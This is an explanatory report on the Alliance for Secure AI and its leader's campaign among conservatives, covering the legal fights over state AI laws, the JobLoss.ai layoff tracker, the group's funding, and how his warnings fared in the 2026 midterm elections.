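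The task force's first win came quickly, in a case brought by Musk's company xAI, which sued on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department joined two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked the law three days after that, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), by a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank generally skeptical of technology regulation. Colorado gave way so fast that the case is weak evidence of how a state would do if it fought, but lawmakers there went on to advance a narrower replacement.

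Other states have kept passing AI laws; Legis1 counted 38 that did so in 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which covers large developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The administration can still sue states or withhold money from them, but Congress does not appear to have passed a general law overriding state AI laws.

The coalition against preemption will be harder to hold together if Congress offers something in return. LawAI expects that any new moratorium will need to come with a substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing. KEYT, a California television station, reported early in 2026 that Bannon, Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, all wanted states to keep the right to make their own rules. A federal law with strict safety testing might satisfy Sanders and still offend DeSantis. The Alliance would then have to choose between the testing it asks for and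 some of its allies.

The Alliance's own work in the states looks professional rather than grassroots. VPAP's *The Alliance for Secure AI Action* shows that Parikh registered as a lobbyist in Virginia on December 11, 2025, with Steinhauser as the principal contact. The group also publishes *The Alliance AI Brief*, a weekly newsletter for federal and state policymakers and their staff. Steinhauser's work for FreedomWorks took him to more than 40 states, so his interest in state capitols is unsurprising, though no source makes the connection. The Alliance's state work so far lacks the other half of that job, the local volunteers who fill a hearing room or call a legislator's office.

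### Counting lost jobs

In March 2026 the Alliance launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts layoffs linked to AI. Michalewski (2026), in *Four tools that measure AI's impact on the job market*, a review on the site of a recruitment software company, explains how it works. Staff collect reports of mass layoffs since January 1, 2025 from the Associated Press, Reuters, CNBC and other large outlets, and put each one into one of three categories:

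- "explicit", when the company itself cited AI or automation
- "blamed", when credible media identified AI as the main cause
- "mixed", when AI appeared alongside other reasons for restructuring

Mixed cases are the weakest evidence, because a company might cut 1,000 jobs mainly to save money and mention AI in passing. Explicit cases don't prove that AI caused the cuts either, since executives may prefer telling investors that they are adopting AI to admitting that sales are poor. In a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, Rogers (2026) blamed the jobs slump on hype about AI rather than on AI itself. Steinhauser himself dismissed corporate phrases such as "becoming more efficient" as excuses in his April op-ed, yet the tracker's best evidence is companies' own statements.

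The published totals are hard to reconcile. Michalewski saw a figure of more than 68,000 for the United States alone, apparently in March. On April 6, Steinhauser gave a worldwide figure of more than 90,000. The wiki article *Alliance for Secure AI* gives the highest published total, 127,000 as of April, but doesn't make clear which countries it covers. A jump from 90,000 to 127,000 within weeks needs an explanation, such as a few very large layoffs or a change in what the site counts.

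Steinhauser also compared the 90,000 with about 2,000 a year earlier, called it a 4,400 percent increase, and wrote that the trend was "moving in only one direction", though a running total can only rise. If both figures count from January 2025, the first covers three months and the second fifteen, so even a steady rate would have multiplied the total by five. The monthly rate, a fairer measure, still rose elevenfold, from roughly 670 in early 2025 to about 7,300 over the following year. Some of that increase is probably real, and some may come from companies and reporters mentioning AI more readily.

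*AI Layoffs Are Buying the One Thing Every Competitor Will Have Too* (Goryachev, 2026) reports a larger count from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts and employers' stated reasons for them. Challenger attributed 184,538 American cuts to AI from 2023 through July 2026, more than 112,000 of them in the first seven months of 2026. The Alliance's total of 127,000 is lower even though its definition is looser, since JobLoss.ai accepts a journalist's judgment and Challenger relies on the reasons employers give. But the Alliance's count starts in 2025 and ends three months before Challenger's. Those different dates could account for the whole gap, so the comparison can't settle whether the Alliance's count is too high.

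These figures all come from statements about layoffs, and other evidence is less dramatic. Gallup asked Americans who were out of work after a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words, and in early 2026 only 1 percent named AI, though workers may not know why their employer chose them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records and found no widespread loss of jobs, but a 19 percent employment gap for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. A layoff tracker would miss much of that kind of gap, because companies don't announce the beginners they decide not to hire. It also leaves out new work, such as building data centers.

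JobLoss.ai is more useful as a campaign tool than as a measure of the labor market. It gives reporters a growing number to cite, and it supports the case for the Hawley-Warner bill by showing that someone has to piece the figures together from news stories. It also has a form for people who have lost jobs to AI, which could collect testimony and identify potential activists. The form would help with organizing only if someone called the people who filled it in. It is the closest thing at the Alliance to what Steinhauser's staff did in 2014, when they wrote down names and recorded people on video, though this comparison is an inference.

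The Alliance's use of the database in its campaign has also lacked candor. Steinhauser's April op-ed cited "the new database JobLoss.AI" as if it were an outside authority. The note at the end identified him as head of the Alliance but didn't mention that the Alliance runs the database.

### Money and independence

Public records contain little information about who funds this work. Granted AI, a site that compiles data on nonprofits, lists Future Tech Insights Inc., apparently the Alliance's legal name, as a San Francisco charity with $100,000 in assets and $100,000 in annual revenue. Those figures can't reflect the Alliance's current operations, because a six-figure ad buy alone would have used up the year's revenue, and the group also has about ten employees and an office near the Capitol. They may be placeholders or early estimates.

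A full tax return would show how much the Alliance raises and what it pays its leaders, but probably not who gives the money, because public charities can withhold donors' names from the published version. Private foundations must list their grants, so a gift from one would appear in the foundation's return. A gift through a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity manages for a donor, would normally appear under that charity's name.

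The gap matters because some conservatives distrust the money behind AI safety groups. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative organization, charges that effective altruist donors hire Republicans as "cover". The charge resembles the old astroturfing complaint against FreedomWorks, but it comes from the right. It would apply to the Alliance only if such donors fund the group, and nobody seems to have shown that they do.

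Even where the money does come from effective altruists, calling the Republicans they hire "cover" assumes they have no real say or don't believe what they say. Donors of every kind look for people who already agree with them and whom a new audience will trust, and a Republican who takes such a job may be sincere. A better test is whether the employee can take a position the donors dislike. Outsiders can't apply that test to Steinhauser without knowing who the Alliance's donors are.

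## Speaking to conservatives: faith, states' rights and an election warning

Steinhauser is valuable to the Alliance largely because he can talk to conservatives. In interviews since 2025 he has given them at least six reasons to worry about AI, ranging from theology to electricity costs. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, his communications director, Peyton Hornberger, told Woolf that concerns about AI fall into "two big buckets", one for acute harms and one for existential and long-term risks. Most of Steinhauser's reasons belong in the first bucket, although he seems more worried about the second.

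### Faith, family and Big Tech

The religious argument applies most directly to superintelligence. Steinhauser told Woolf that people on the right are uneasy because they believe God created humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them. He summed this up as "man's place in the cosmos". He told The Verge that he hears "again and again" from faith leaders and ordinary people in Texas that AI will try to replace God, because people discuss it as if it were omniscient.

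A successful safety test would not answer this objection. If engineers proved they could switch off a superintelligence, that might reassure someone who feared losing control of it, but they would still have built something meant to surpass human beings. So the argument supports a ban on superintelligence better than it supports the testing and liability rules the Alliance asks for. It is also little use against narrower dangers, such as a program that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, because people don't see such a program as a god.

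Religious conservatives also disagree about what to do. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and did not want it to slow down. At that year's National Conservatism conference, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a literal holy war against AI developers, according to *Excerpts on AI*. Steinhauser's phrasing is mild enough to suit both camps and does not show which one he agrees with.

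He has more evidence to work with on children. He mentioned a *60 Minutes* report on the chatbot company Character.AI to The Verge, and said Texas lawmakers were worried about suicides and mental health crises related to AI. In September 2025 he predicted a backlash from parents and compared the mood to the early Tea Party. (The remarks appear in Evotek's *Trump’s AI Ambition Sparks Deep Division Among MAGA Conservatives*, apparently an unsigned rewrite of a Politico article that Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'* summarized at the time.)

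Child safety appeals to conservatives who otherwise want little regulation. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf she wanted her state to keep its "light touch" but not to "beta-test on our kids". Her concern supports age limits and liability for harmful chatbots. It hardly applies to the most powerful models, because a company could keep every minor off its products and still train a system it couldn't control.

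Steinhauser has a similar worry about adults. He asked The Fayette County Record how people who stop reading and writing for themselves could be expected to vote rationally. This harm would come from AI working as intended, so testing for malfunctions wouldn't catch it.

Most of these arguments draw on Steinhauser's distrust of Big Tech, which is based partly on its record with social media. In a Daily Herald story he said a "small cabal of tech bros" was pressing Trump, and added that "MAGA is not for this". The Alliance has also criticized OpenAI for subpoenaing AI safety nonprofits, according to the wiki article *Alliance for Secure AI*. These complaints are a fair argument for outside supervision, but they don't show that superintelligence is dangerous. They can also backfire, because people who distrust the companies may also distrust the companies' warnings.

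In September 2026, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Senator Cruz dismissed much of this as "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted government to lock in their dominance, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses used to ask him for regulation because they wanted less competition. Both senators were using the distrust that Steinhauser encourages as a reason to do nothing.

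### States, counties and data centers

The states' rights argument is about who may regulate AI, regardless of how dangerous it is. It helps the Alliance defend existing state laws, but it also leaves states free to pass none. It is also poorly suited to superintelligence, because Texas can't protect itself from a system that escapes from a laboratory in California.

Steinhauser told The Verge that many conservatives had supported the Tenth Amendment "at least in theory", and that they defend it harder when Washington tries to overturn something they have worked on. Paxton's first reaction to the moratorium, for example, was that it would undo a child-protection law the legislature had just passed.

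Republican voters seem less attached to states' rights on AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey from February and March 2026, 48 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, only 15 percent wanted the states to, and the rest weren't sure. In *New poll*, published by the industry group TechNet, 68 percent of all voters agreed in November 2025 that state and local authorities should not set AI security standards. But two polls by the conservative Institute for Family Studies and YouGov found that voters opposed letting Washington override state AI laws, according to The Verge.

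These results can all be true if people want Congress to act but don't want it to cancel state laws without offering anything in return. The sponsors also had reasons to choose wording that helped their side. Appeals to federalism probably work better on state legislators, who have their own laws to defend, than on the public.

Local control over data centers is a more popular cause. By the time Steinhauser spoke to the Record, Fayette County's commissioners had asked the state for more authority to regulate the centers. He said companies liked rural areas partly because there were "fewer people to push back", and he urged residents to push back. He also wanted the companies to cover the extra energy costs and praised Trump for pressing them on it.

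PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that opposition to data centers rose from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer. Republicans were more negative than Democrats, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, and people complained about electricity costs, land, water and the lack of jobs. This opposition is closer to the Tea Party of 2009 than anything parents have organized against chatbots, because residents are angry about a specific problem they can raise at a county meeting.

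But a company could address nearly all of these complaints by using recycled water and building its own power plant, then train whatever AI it liked there. Steinhauser told the Record that he was more concerned about what companies were building in the data centers than about noise, water or energy. Local opposition might still slow AI development by accident. TechYes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026), a repost of an article from The Verge, cites an estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. The argument for local control is also in tension with the one for states' rights, because counties get their powers from the state. Texas could overrule Fayette County much as the federal government tried to overrule Texas.

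### China and the case for speed

Steinhauser's warnings about Chinese cyberattacks support the case for stronger defenses and the chip controls the Alliance wants, but they don't address the possibility that an American company loses control of its own system. They also clash with the rest of his message. In the interview where he warned the Record about the speed of cyber warfare, he also said of AI, "let's slow this down a little bit".

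He could reconcile the two by speeding up the development of defensive tools while delaying superintelligence. This would be hard, because a general model that gets better at programming usually gets better at finding security flaws too, so slowing one means slowing the other. His advice on data centers makes it harder, since a country that blocks them has less computing power to race with.

Trump attacked this weak point in September 2026, writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina was milder, telling Raw Story that the companies shouldn't slow down, because China wasn't slowing down, but should focus their engineers on safety.

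Voters may be readier than either man to accept delay. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cited, 60 percent of voters thought the country should slow down to make AI safe even if China got ahead. But respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster this, and their support might not survive a serious Chinese attack. Some conservatives had already stopped relying on the China argument. The Washington Examiner's *Blaming China won’t save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* (2026), an op-ed published days before Trump's post, said supermajorities of both parties opposed data centers.

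### The December 2025 forecast

Steinhauser told The Verge in December 2025 that Republicans were listening to the industry's money and threats and "not seeing around the corner". He wanted them to think six to nine months ahead, to the summer before the midterm elections. If the economy turned bad, he said, Republicans would "own" it, AI would be "a huge part of that story", and voters would ask why the party had given Big Tech so much leeway. He added that a bad economy wasn't inevitable.

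Steinhauser expected the AI industry to spend $250 million to $300 million on lobbying, political committees and nonprofits. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's main super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), Leading the Future, had entered nearly 30 races by June 2026. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the two biggest AI committees had together raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June.

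The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission, an arm of Leading the Future, spent about $747,000 through late February to help Chris Gober win the Republican nomination to replace Steinhauser's old client Michael McCaul. That was nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf. One of the group's ads called him a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI. Most ads from AI committees in Texas also left the subject out, which suggests that the industry's strategists agreed with Steinhauser about how Republican voters felt about AI.

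It is less clear whether the money determined Republican policy. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that the committees were backing candidates who already agreed with them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, thought lawmakers might still fear angering such a rich industry. Steinhauser made an exception for Cruz, who he said fights for things because he believes in them, and cited Cruz's campaigning against ethanol subsidies in Iowa.

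On the other side, Public First Action, a group that favors stronger safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic, announced a $15 million campaign in July 2026 for Republicans who had backed guardrails, including Senators Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the two sides spent a combined $27 million in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and that the winner rebuffed both.

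Steinhauser had told The Verge that Republicans supported a moratorium because "that's what the AI industry wants". The events of September fit that explanation worst. When the heads of the leading companies asked for federal legislation, Trump attacked the warnings, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress was in no hurry either. Republican leaders may have been following one part of the industry, the investors around Andreessen Horowitz, but those investors' views also matched what many Republicans already thought about regulation and China.

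### What Republican voters thought

Steinhauser was partly right about public opinion. In the Annenberg survey, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 7 percent said it had done too much. But another 39 percent were content, so "MAGA is not for this" is an overstatement. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported that 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as among Democrats. By September, 17 percent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters told pollsters that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

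Their representatives mostly hadn't followed them. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found that views in Congress had come to divide along party lines, with most Republicans favoring a hands-off approach. Some Republicans in close races did adjust their positions. Senator Susan Collins of Maine spoke of balancing AI's promise with its risks, and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". A committee that Trump funds even attacked a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centers.

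The party's leaders had a reasonable excuse for ignoring all this, because voters worried about AI but few ranked it near the top of their concerns. A worry like that can decide very few votes. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent called AI the country's biggest issue and 3 percent the second biggest, while 29 percent put the cost of living first. A September ranking had AI in 22nd place. Steinhauser had said in 2026 that job loss could become voters' main worry about AI by the summer, and by September 80 percent did think mass unemployment was at least somewhat likely.

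### The primaries and the midterms

Two of Steinhauser's former clients, Cornyn and Crenshaw, had already lost their primaries. Neither defeat is much of a test of his forecast, because nothing suggests that AI decided the races. Steinhauser doesn't appear to have commented publicly on either result.

Democrats won back control of Congress on November 3, 2026. Voters who called the economy bad chose Democrats for the House, as did those whose finances had worsened over two years (CBS News, 2026). In *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, Knox (2026) reported that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy and strongly preferred Democrats on it. Republicans did "own" the economy, but this was the safest part of the forecast, since American voters usually blame the president's party when they feel poorer.

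Voters were mostly unhappy about prices. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten named the economy as the top issue, and most expressed concern about the cost of gas and groceries. Steinhauser had imagined a different kind of bad economy, in which companies automated jobs and froze hiring, possibly while an investment bubble burst. AI may have added to the discontent by raising electricity bills, but that is a smaller role than he gave it.

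No national exit poll seems to have shown that AI moved votes. The closest evidence is from Ohio, where Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted. CBS News (2026) found that voters there who opposed a data center in their own community backed Brown. If Republicans are as hostile to data centers as Brookings reported, this is some evidence that the issue won him votes, because party loyalty alone would not explain why opponents of data centers favored the Democrat. But many of those voters could have chosen Brown because of the economy and also disliked data centers. Even if the issue did win him votes, those voters were worried about electricity, land and water, which concern Steinhauser less than superintelligence does.

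Steinhauser doesn't appear to have said since the election whether he thinks his warning came true. Democrats take the majority in January, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille (2026), *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Trump can still veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the Alliance will need Republican votes for any law he opposes.
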